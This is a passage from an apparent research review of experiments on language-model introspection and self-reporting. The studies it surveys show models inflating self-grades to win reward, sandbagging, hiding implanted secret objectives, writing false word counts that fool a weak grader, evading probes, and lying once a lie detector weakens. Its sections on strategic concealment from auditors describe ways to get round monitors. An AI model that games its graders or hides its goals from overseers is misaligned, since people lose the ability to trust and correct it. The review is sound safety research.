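Lindsey couldn't test the fourth criterion directly, but asking the model whether it detects an injected thought gives some indirect evidence, because an urge to say "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". An answer counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming the concept and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would do the same about one time in twenty. The injections also didn't make it say "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

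Opus 4.1 failed in most trials, often by saying that it detected nothing. Some of these denials were odd. With "ocean" injected, for example, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had obviously affected the reply, but the reply alone can't show whether the model had registered an injection or had just become more likely to mention the sea.

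### Information that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for internal signs that a model had detected an injected concept even when it denied doing so. They injected the concept into layers 21 to 42 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They had written that exchange in advance to keep the model from finding clues in its own wording. They then removed the injection before asking about it, so any evidence had to come from the stored activations of the earlier text.

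The model almost always denied the injection. Its probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last, they found a clear difference between the two conditions starting at about layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

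Information in the prompt could bring out some of this signal. The experimenters added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a language model can draw on its earlier activations. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose only to 0.8%.

The intermediate layers also held information about which concept the experimenters had injected. In a separate test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, the reading at layer 62 was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". A general disturbance could not have produced such specific answers. But the injected pattern may have persisted, in which case the model would have been reading out a concept without recognising that anyone had put it there.

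The documents may change which answer seems appropriate more than they change what the model can detect. Other results don't fit well with the explanation that the model reported more because it had learned the truth about its abilities. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as fine-tuning gave similar results to the correct description. When asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model was 68% accurate without any document and 84% accurate with meaningless filler text, compared with 50% for guessing. In Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

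The drop in the last layers could also have another explanation. A network that accumulated some evidence for "yes" and then combined it with a strong default of "no" would produce much the same curve. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not identify which parts of the network weaken the signal.

### Components that control whether a model reports

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from September 2026, traced such a decision to specific attention heads in three other models, with 4 to 12 billion weights. The experimenters either injected a concept at one of ten labelled words or changed nothing, and the model had to give the word's label or answer "none". After an injection, the models chose the right word between 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

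In each model's middle layers, the experimenters found 32 "gate heads", about 3 or 4% of all its heads, that influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which word it named. To separate the two effects, the experimenters copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model usually named the word from the router heads' run. When the experimenters reset the gate heads to their values from an unaltered run, the model reported fewer changes, even if the router heads still carried the injection's location.

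A model can therefore encode the location of a disturbance in the heads that help it name the location and still answer "none". The experimenters caused this by overwriting the gate heads, so it isn't evidence that models withhold locations on their own. The gate heads may only set how much evidence the model needs before it reports a change.

### When a probe knows more than the model reports

Models can also fail to report what they register when nobody interferes with the reporting. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models with up to 15 billion weights whether something had altered their computation. The probability that their answers rated a randomly chosen altered run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one was 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alterations,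 a linear probe on the same activations distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but stated less confidence in it after an alteration. Its confidence scored 0.647 on Ferrara's measure. This drop in confidence is better evidence that the model registered the alteration than the probe's success is, because the alteration affected the model's output. But an alteration might make a model less confident about any question, including questions unrelated to its internal states.

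The probe results are easy to overinterpret. The early copy of OLMo that Rubin and colleagues tested answered at chance when their probe was almost perfect, but it had been trained on only 8.4 billion words or parts of words, a tiny fraction of its eventual training data. Nobody had yet trained it to be an assistant or to deny anything about itself. It presumably hadn't learned to turn the trace that the probe detected into an answer, which would explain the results without concealment.

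The gap in the finished base model also depended on where the experimenters made the change. When the changes were equally strong, the model located 89.6% of those made at layer 0 but only 37.7% of those made at layer 6. A low score in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model can't report a change, and even weaker evidence that it is hiding one.

### Changing a state on request

To mislead auditors who also read its activations, a model would need some control over those activations. Lindsey tested for such control by asking models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Both instructions contain the word, so its presence in the prompt can't explain a difference in activations between them. In every model tested, the activations matched the pattern for the word more strongly when the model was told to think about it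 than when it was told not to. Even when it was told not to, the match was stronger than for a word the prompt hadn't mentioned. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction.

*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* tested 25 open-weight models and found that most could strengthen a concept in their activations and adjust its strength on request, but almost none could reduce it below its normal level, and larger models were no better.

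Copying a sentence doesn't require a model to think about aquariums, so keeping that concept weak doesn't interfere with the copying. It would be harder for a model to hide a concept it needs for its task, such as a goal it is pursuing, and Lindsey's experiment didn't test that.

### The case against introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that the evidence doesn't establish introspection in a strong sense, which for them requires both privileged access and second-order computation. A model has privileged access if its report depends on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own representations, for example that one of them is abnormal.

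Some experiments fail the first requirement. Singh and colleagues re-examined one in which earlier researchers gave models false statements that conflicted with what the models had learned, such as "The capital of France is Rome." The researchers measured how strongly the model represented each competing belief, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict. It did about as well as the models or better. When predicting the strength of the learned belief, it scored 50% against 46% for Llama-3-70B and 57% against 48% for Gemma-3-27B. They suspect that it relied on a simple cue such as how common the names are. A model that seems to report a conflict between its beliefs may therefore be responding only to how well known the country is.

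Concept injection meets the first requirement because the text doesn't change. But in Lindsey's design, "somebody altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which the model registered. Singh and colleagues added trials without injection in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they often reported an injected thought in the new trials too. When the answer options included one for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen was strongly biased toward answering that there had been no intervention.

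If the model in the ocean example registered only that something was unusual, it didn't contradict itself when it denied an injected thought. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 more broadly whether it was experiencing anything unusual. An injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the contrast between the two explanations, and counts detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. On either view, a model could register a disturbance and say that all was normal, but experimenters could show this only by asking about what the model had actually registered.

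Injection may also shift any answer the model is unsure of. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no effect on questions with obvious answers. But on questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" moved by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, this shift was larger than the one on the question about injection. *Introspection or entropy?* also compares questions about injection with unrelated factual ones, and concludes that current open models fail to meet conditions necessary for introspection. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that a search across layers and injection strengths found no answer that met Lindsey's strict standard.

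In *LLM Introspection* (2026), the broadest sceptical review so far, Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the results fairly messy and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, which weakens the case for genuine introspection. One such factor is that many models deny having mental states as part of how they present themselves. A model with this habit will correctly say that it detects nothing whenever there is nothing to detect. The lack of false alarms in Lindsey's results, which seemed impressive, may therefore be due in large part to this habit.

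Shiller considers the question open. The most promising models belong to companies, and outsiders can't inject anything into them. Since simpler explanations can account for similar results in open models, Shiller argues that researchers with access to the companies' models now have to show that those models are different. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach models to tell an injection from a manipulated prompt.

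### Where the denials come from

If models habitually deny having mental states, their "no" is also poor evidence that they have registered nothing. Lindsey found signs of this habit in some older Claude models, which were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Versions trained to avoid refusals performed better, though some also claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, raised many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injections.

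Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, took a known pattern in Gemma3-27B's activations that is associated with refusing requests and removed it while the model ran. The detection rate for injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model also named the right concept in 24.1% of injection trials, up from 4.6%. Removing the refusal pattern had a similar effect in four other models. Models also detected more injections after training on pairs of answers that favoured claiming thoughts and internal states over denying them.

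A simple calculation suggests that the removal may have changed little in what Gemma registers. It assumes that every trial produces an internal score for how strong the evidence of an injection is, and that the model answers "yes" when the score exceeds a threshold *t*. The scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0 without an injection and *s* with one. After the removal, the 7.3% false-alarm rate puts *t* at 1.45, and the 63.8% detection rate puts *s* at 1.81. If *t* rises to 3.04 and *s* stays the same, the detection rate falls to 10.8%, as in the original model, and the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.1%, which would be hard to distinguish from the 0% that Macar and colleagues observed. The original model may therefore have had the same evidence but a much higher threshold for answering "yes". The two pairs of percentages are consistent with this explanation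 but can't prove it.

Other results support this. Macar and colleagues found "gate" features in Gemma's later layers that promote a default "no", and earlier features that respond to an injection and suppress the gates. They also trained a single list of numbers that is added to the model's activations for every input. Adding it raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of its training, without increasing false alarms. Because the list is always the same, it can't carry information about whether there was an injection, so that information must come from the rest of the model.

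Besides teaching denial, assistant training seems to help models tell when a thought has been injected. Macar and colleagues compared copies of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. The copy trained only to imitate good answers was more likely to claim an injected thought when there was none than when there was one. The model first learned to tell the two cases apart when training began to use pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The pairs didn't need to cover any particular subject, so the ability doesn't seem to come from lessons about introspection. Before this stage, the model said "yes" too often for its answer to mean much. Defaulting to "no" hides some true detections but makes a "yes" more informative.

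Macar and colleagues used different models and a different set-up from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, whose Qwen model may have denied injections for another reason. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that assistant training may have penalised claims to unusual abilities, that the text models learn from may contain few such claims, or that a model may answer a strange question with a cautious "no". They did not test these explanations, none of which requires the model to have a goal either. In this report's terms, a denial that scored well in training is a reward-shaped report.

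An experimenter could test for strategic denial by telling the model in some trials that admitting to an injection would lead to retraining, and in others that nobody would act on its answer. These experiments didn't make that comparison, and they gave the models nothing to gain by denying an injection. They do show that some models can carry information about a disturbance that their answers omit. If a model had a reason to hide such information, a trained habit of denial would already produce the same answer, and an auditor who saw only the answer couldn't tell whether the denial was strategic or habitual.

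## Experiments on rewarding models for what they say about themselves

The injection experiments did not reward the models for their answers. Africa and Ting (2025) tested the opposite case, in which a model's statement about its own work determines its reward. Their study, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, came out of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Wireheading means getting reward by manipulating how performance is measured instead of by doing the task well.

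### Grading one's own work

Africa and Ting first prove a condition under which wireheading beats honest work. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on what the grader observes, which may differ from what the model achieved. Suppose that some manipulation always earns 1 and is always available, while honest work earns at most *m* on average, with *m* below 1. If each later step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, then manipulating at every step is worth

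$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

Working honestly for one step and manipulating from then on is worth at most *m* + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating from the start is worth at least 1 − *m* more, so the best policy manipulates at every step, whatever the discount factor γ. This follows almost directly from the assumptions that manipulation always succeeds and carries no penalty. If graders caught it often enough to bring its average reward below *m*, honest work could be the better policy.

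Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In the control arm, an outside score set the reward and the model gave no grade. In the second arm, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. Both grading arms used the same prompt.

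On the summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. On the film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when grades set the reward. When grades didn't set the reward, the gap was zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic. Llama mostly stopped summarising once its own grades set its reward. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its summaries scored about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control arm. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

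Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because the task is ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that the gap can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20. The 0.55 is also hard to interpret, because the outside score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary. A good summary may share few of them, so a model that gives it 0.75 isn't necessarily overconfident. Comparing the two grading arms avoids this problem, though some of the 0.37 difference probably comes from worse summaries rather than higher grades.

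These grades are reports shaped by reward. Ignoring the grades when setting the reward removed most of the problem on two tasks. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands what people do with its grades, because it could inflate them to influence whether developers deploy it. Their experiment didn't test such strategic reports.

### Training a model to admit mistakes

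Developers can also train for honesty directly, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. The model went from always denying its secret objective to almost always admitting it. Their 770 training exchanges used 385 questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. They trained the model on the answers as well as the admissions, so it also learned to make mistakes.

The tests used four tasks of 20 to 150 turns. The secret objectives were to book expensive flights, share a user's location with an outsider, get a student's email address, and send a student a suspicious link. When the trained model had no secret objective, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time.

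Li and colleagues also tested whether the model would say what the objective was. They split each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The original model revealed none, even when the experimenters inserted an earlier reply in which it seemed to confess. In a harder version, the instructions included an innocent cover story for the model to use if it slipped. The trained model revealed just as much on three of the four tasks.

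The training changed the model's answers about its secret objective but did not make it less likely to carry out that objective. Further experiments suggest why the answers changed. When Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves and trained the model only to admit that they were wrong, it revealed no details on any task. GPT-4.1 could already say correctly whether such answers were true 99% of the time, so there was little dishonesty to correct. Training it only to give wrong answers lowered that figure to 72%. The full method may therefore work by making the model less honest and correcting that dishonesty at the same time.

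Another experiment used questions so hard that GPT-4.1 got them wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. The wider effect on secret objectives mostly disappeared when the training labels followed the truth, but most of it came back when they followed what the model believed. Encouragingly, this suggests the model learned something about reporting its beliefs and not just a habit of saying "my answer was false". But it also means training labels have to match the model's beliefs, which developers may not know.

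Two other results make the high score less impressive. After training, the model followed developers' instructions over conflicting requests from users 61% of the time, down from 72%. Since the secrecy was an instruction, some of the confessions may have been disobedience, though Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. They also questioned the trained model about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. It detected secret objectives almost as well in these, though it no longer resisted cover stories. It therefore didn't need to have done the task itself to detect an objective, because it could read the objective in the transcript's instructions.

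### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty during reinforcement learning. After GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it receives a further instruction to write a confession. In the confession, the model lists the requirements its answer should have met, judges whether it met them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

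In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the confession rate depends on how often it misbehaved. It would have confessed to about 91% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half the cases, but only 78% if it misbehaved in a fifth.

A more informative experiment used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader increasingly accepted these false counts. But the confessions became more honest during the same training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

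In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by saying that honesty is the easiest option for the model. Writing a correct text may be hard, but it is easy to show that a text is wrong and to check the admission. As in the earlier reward calculation, if a false confession fools the grader half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time.

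The argument is convincing for word counts, because anyone can count the words the model points to. It is much weaker for internal states. A grader who reads "I suspected that this was a test" cannot check the claim in the same way, and may find "I suspected nothing" equally believable, in which case honest confessions have no advantage. Checking the confession against the model's activations would provide evidence, but would also reward the model for changing those activations.

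A follow-up comparison by Barak and colleagues found a case that may show this limit. Training improved most confessions, mainly by replacing expressions of uncertainty with clear admissions. But confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), in which the model had learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but the model still left out its reason, the part of the confession that no grader could have checked against the answers.

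It is also unclear how much dishonesty there was for the training to remove. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer but no obvious reason to hide the misbehavior afterwards. OpenAI found that most missing confessions came from real confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. Confessions may therefore have improved more from thorough checking than from greater honesty. That would be useful, but it would be weak evidence about a model that is trying to conceal something.

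Both confession training and Li and colleagues' method change the weights the model uses for ordinary tasks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona in an adapter that stays off while the main model answers.

### One adapter for many models

Shenoy and colleagues also trained the reporter separately, using hundreds of models with known behaviours. After ordinary fine-tuning, their adapter often described behaviours that a model didn't have, so they added a stage of preference training, which makes better answers more probable relative to worse ones. They attached the adapter to models not used in the first stage, collected its reports, and had another model score them from 1 to 10. Each preferred report scored at least 7, and at least 2 points more than the one it was paired with. Some pairs contrasted the true description with descriptions of unrelated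 behaviours. This stage improved reports on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behaviour.

The main test was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as covertly serving a country's interests. Its makers had trained the models to deny these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads activations.

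The adapter's reports were less complete on models further from its training data. Nine models answered harmful requests if the requests were encrypted. The adapter helped identify the harmful behaviour at least once in seven of them, but its reports never mentioned the encryption. Another model had learned 52 habits that exploit the flaws of an automated grader. It reported 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it. It never reported the objective behind all 52, which was to please the grader.

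The weakest result concerned deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. In an earlier auditing game, one team trained two models to sandbag, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. But the details were usually wrong. A typical report said that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the user gave a password, a claim that came from the adapter's training examples.

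A claim of sandbagging is therefore about twice as likely from a model that sandbags as from one that doesn't. If an auditor thought beforehand that 5% of models sandbag, one such claim should raise the estimated chance that this model does to about 10%. Asking the same model many times would measure its rate of claims more precisely but wouldn't show the cause. Shenoy and colleagues note that the two sandbagging models may have shared an unrelated feature with the adapter's training models. The researchers also had no harmless model of the same size to use as a control.

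The reports also depend on the examples used to train the adapter. When Shenoy and colleagues included 100 harmless models in its training, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that the harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour. When they applied an adapter to the original model, many of the reported behaviours came from the adapter's training examples.

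An invented confession can be quite specific. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), experimenters trained student models to imitate teachers with implanted behaviours and then asked the students to confess. A control student whose teacher had no implanted behaviour still confessed to misaligned-sounding goals about maximising engagement and data, with details that largely followed from the question.

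Despite these errors, the models seem to hold information about their own behaviour that a small intervention can get them to report. On a smaller model, Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single fixed list of numbers added at one layer. Correct reports were 2.38 times as common with the list as without it. The information must have come from the model, as with the fixed list that Macar and colleagues added to Gemma's activations.

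### Changes that nobody implanted for the test

Developers are often more worried about changes they didn't intend. For example, fine-tuning a model on ordinary customer-service conversations might make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models from a public website. They tested each version and the original model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and scored how far the answers complied. They then trained adapters to report whether a version had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

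The researchers compared an ordinary introspection adapter with a new design that receives the original model's activations and the changes from fine-tuning as separate inputs. They also trained a probe on the models' activations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the direction of change. "Most common" is the score from always giving the most frequent answer in the training data.

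| Test | Original model | Most common | Probe | Ordinary adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New versions, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Familiar versions, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 43.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 45.0 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| New versions, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
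| | Gemma3-12B | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The last two rows are closest to the situation of an auditor who has an unfamiliar model and a new concern. In those rows, the ordinary adapter did worse than always giving the same answer, and the new one did clearly better only on Qwen. The probe also did well enough elsewhere that Yoshida and colleagues see no clear practical advantage in using adapters to choose between these labels. However, adapters can also describe a change in words. Their written reports scored much higher than the fine-tuned models' own reports in every test, though the adapters' reports were also worse on new categories.

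The experiment is more realistic than one with implanted quirks, because nobody chose the changes to suit the test. But it doesn't test concealment, since the downloaded models had no known reason to hide how they had changed. Without an adapter, they were simply bad at describing the changes.

### When researchers supply the concealment

None of these experiments directly tests whether report training could also expose a model that had learned to conceal something during its developers' own training, which is what an auditor would like to conclude. Li and colleagues instructed their model to conceal something, and AuditBench deliberately trained its models to do so.

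Some of the evidence still supports the conclusion. The AuditBench models had acquired their behaviours by different methods from the models used to train the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues also trained adapters on top of models that already had a hidden behaviour, without teaching the adapters to report it. The adapters still reported the two behaviours tested 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added later and 0% without an adapter. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) found that agents trained to report misbehaviour they had been told to commit also reported misbehaviour nobody had asked for. OpenAI's model invented its false word counts without being told to deceive, but its confession training ran throughout, so there was never a period when false confessions were the better policy.

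Concealment that develops on its own may be harder to overcome than the kind researchers train into a model. Researchers usually implant a behaviour and then train the model to deny it. The denial may be a fairly separate habit, which would explain why a fixed list of numbers can partly overcome it. If a model learned to conceal a goal over a long period of reinforcement learning, because it repeatedly needed concealment to pursue that goal, there might be no separate habit to remove. This is speculative, since nobody has a confirmed example to examine.

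Selection would also make laboratory success rates misleading. Suppose report training exposes 90 of 100 concealing models, and the developers retrain or discard those 90. The method's success rate is 90%, but it would expose none of the remaining ten. A developer who routinely used report training would be left with the kinds of concealment it misses.

Developers also have no correct labels for a goal they don't know about, so an adapter would have to recognise it from examples of other behaviours. As with the invented passwords, it may describe something unfamiliar in terms of what it has seen. Li and colleagues also caution that a model may act on an objective it learned through training without being able to state it, so such an objective could differ from one written in the model's instructions.

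Researchers may already be able to study cases of concealment they didn't plan. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions attempts by Claude and other AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. Covering up one action is much more limited than hiding a lasting goal, but these cases would be a more natural test than an implanted quirk.

Lindsey gives a more general reason for doubt in the same update, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Honesty learned from school questions or implanted quirks could be just as narrow, and Li and colleagues found that fairly small changes to the training data can remove its wider effects. Poor generalization might sometimes help auditors, because a trained habit of concealment may not extend to questions unlike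 those in training. It would help less against a model that conceals strategically, since such a model could work out from its goal which new questions to answer falsely.

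## Experiments on training a model against a reading of its internals

Suppose developers ask a model after each task whether it was honest, and lower its reward when it answers no. The self-report then works like a probe used in training. It turns an internal state into a signal, and the model gets a higher reward if the signal changes. Experiments that trained models against probes are therefore useful evidence of what could happen if self-reports counted towards reward. A self-report is probably easier to distort than a probe, because training adjusts the weights that produce it, whereas a probe changes only if researchers refit it.

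Several groups have found that models trained against a probe can learn to evade it (for example, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, 2026). Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour. Neither outcome is inevitable, and some experiments that used probes in training produced more truthful models.

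### Rewarding a model for correcting false claims

One of the most detailed examples comes from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims, or hallucinations. Checking a claim properly means searching the web, which is too expensive to do for every answer in reinforcement learning, so they used probes instead. They called the method RLFR, for reinforcement learning from feature rewards.

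Prasad and colleagues started with about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemma answered them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the factual claims in its answers and checked them online. The researchers used the results to fit two monitoring probes to Gemma's activations. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false.

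When that probability is high enough, Gemma sees the claim again in a separate conversation and decides whether to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes, fitted to Gemini's verdicts on such responses, estimate the probability that a retraction or a correction dealt with the error. The reward is

$$\text{reward} = \text{probe score} \times \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance}$$

The original Gemma judges the last two from the text, so an unreadable or off-topic response gets little reward whatever its probe score. Prasad and colleagues also steered the mix towards three corrections for every two retractions, because they expected good retractions to be easier to learn.

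Training lasted 360 steps, and most of the improvement came in the first 300. Computing the rewards for those 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

In the main test, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the reward probes helped choose one to insert into the answer before Gemma continued. False claims fell by 58%. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, the trained model avoided 10 without help. Having corrections in the answer prevented another 35 later, partly because Gemma no longer built on its earlier errors. The responses themselves resolved a net 13.

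Much of this reduction didn't depend on the training. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring probes and its own corrections inserted, made roughly 31% fewer false claims. The 10% reduction is the clearest sign that training changed the model's ordinary behaviour. Gemma made almost as many claims per answer after training as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't achieve this by saying less. Its scores on standard tests stayed about the same, apart from a two-point drop on one test of general knowledge.

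Gemini graded the final answers with the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini tended to accept some kind of false correction, the probes would have learned to reward it and the evaluation would have counted it as a success. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator exploits labelling mistakes in the same way. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

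Retractions are close to self-reports, because they are supposed to express Gemma's uncertainty about its own claims. But the labels came from checking facts, and nobody checked whether Gemma was uncertain when it made each claim. It could learn, for instance, that exact dates are often wrong and retract them for that reason. Those retractions would be useful to readers, but they would not be based on the uncertainty they seem to describe.

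Prasad and colleagues also asked the original Gemma to grade its own responses from 1 to 10. With 256 responses to choose from, selecting by probe resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the errors than selecting by Gemma's grades. The activations evidently contained information missing from the grades. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on Gemini's verdicts, while Gemma had no training in grading.

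### Why the probes read a frozen copy

During training, the software passed the model's text to a frozen copy of the original Gemma, and the reward probes read the copy's activations rather than those of the model being trained. The trained model could therefore raise its score only by changing its text. If the probes had read the trained model directly, the same text could have earned a different score as the weights changed. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a model's representations can drift during reinforcement learning until a probe no longer detects deception, even when the probe has no effect on the reward. The frozen copy avoids this problem, much as a fixed target does in self-report training.

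Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They had the probes choose among 32 responses, once using the frozen copy's activations and once using the trained model's own. The chosen responses fixed or retracted errors at essentially the same rate in both cases. In *Features as Rewards*, a post about the same work, Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations, but calls the result "only a first data point".

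That caution seems right, because the test used a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues say that further training might change the outcome. The probes also only had to rank responses. If training had lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same, but a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score could have stopped working. The monitoring probes used a fixed threshold on the trained model, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. But their scores were never part of the reward, so training did not put the same pressure on them.

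The larger gap is that whenever a probe's score was used in training, the probe read a frozen copy rather than the model being trained. A rewarded self-report would come from the model being trained, so it would be exposed to the training pressure that the frozen copy was meant to remove. RLFR shows that a reading can stay accurate when training can't act on it directly. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about cases where the reading comes from the same weights that are being trained.

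A frozen copy is also limited in what it can detect. It can judge a claim about Napoleon's birthplace as well as the trained model can, because the truth of the claim doesn't depend on who wrote it. But if the trained model has begun to suspect that it is being tested and its text shows no sign of this, the copy may miss the suspicion, since it sees only the text and its own activations may not contain any such suspicion. The method is therefore much better suited to facts about the world than to the hidden states that auditors most want to know about.

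### When training with a lie detector produced honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case in which a model could be rewarded for lying. Their dataset has 65,000 examples, each with an honest answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the information in the prompt. In one example, the model runs an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual happened recently.

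They fitted a lie detector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and used it when labelling the training data. An honest answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, then a lie chosen at random is worth on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

This is less than 1 whenever *t* is above a third, so even a mediocre detector should keep a model honest unless the model has learned which lies the detector misses. In that case the model can earn 2 by telling those lies, and keeping it honest may require a much better detector.

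The results fit this reasoning. When Cundy and Gleave used reinforcement learning with a lie detector, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers if the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% if it caught 57%. Models abruptly became overwhelmingly deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies, far above the one-third that the simple calculation suggests.

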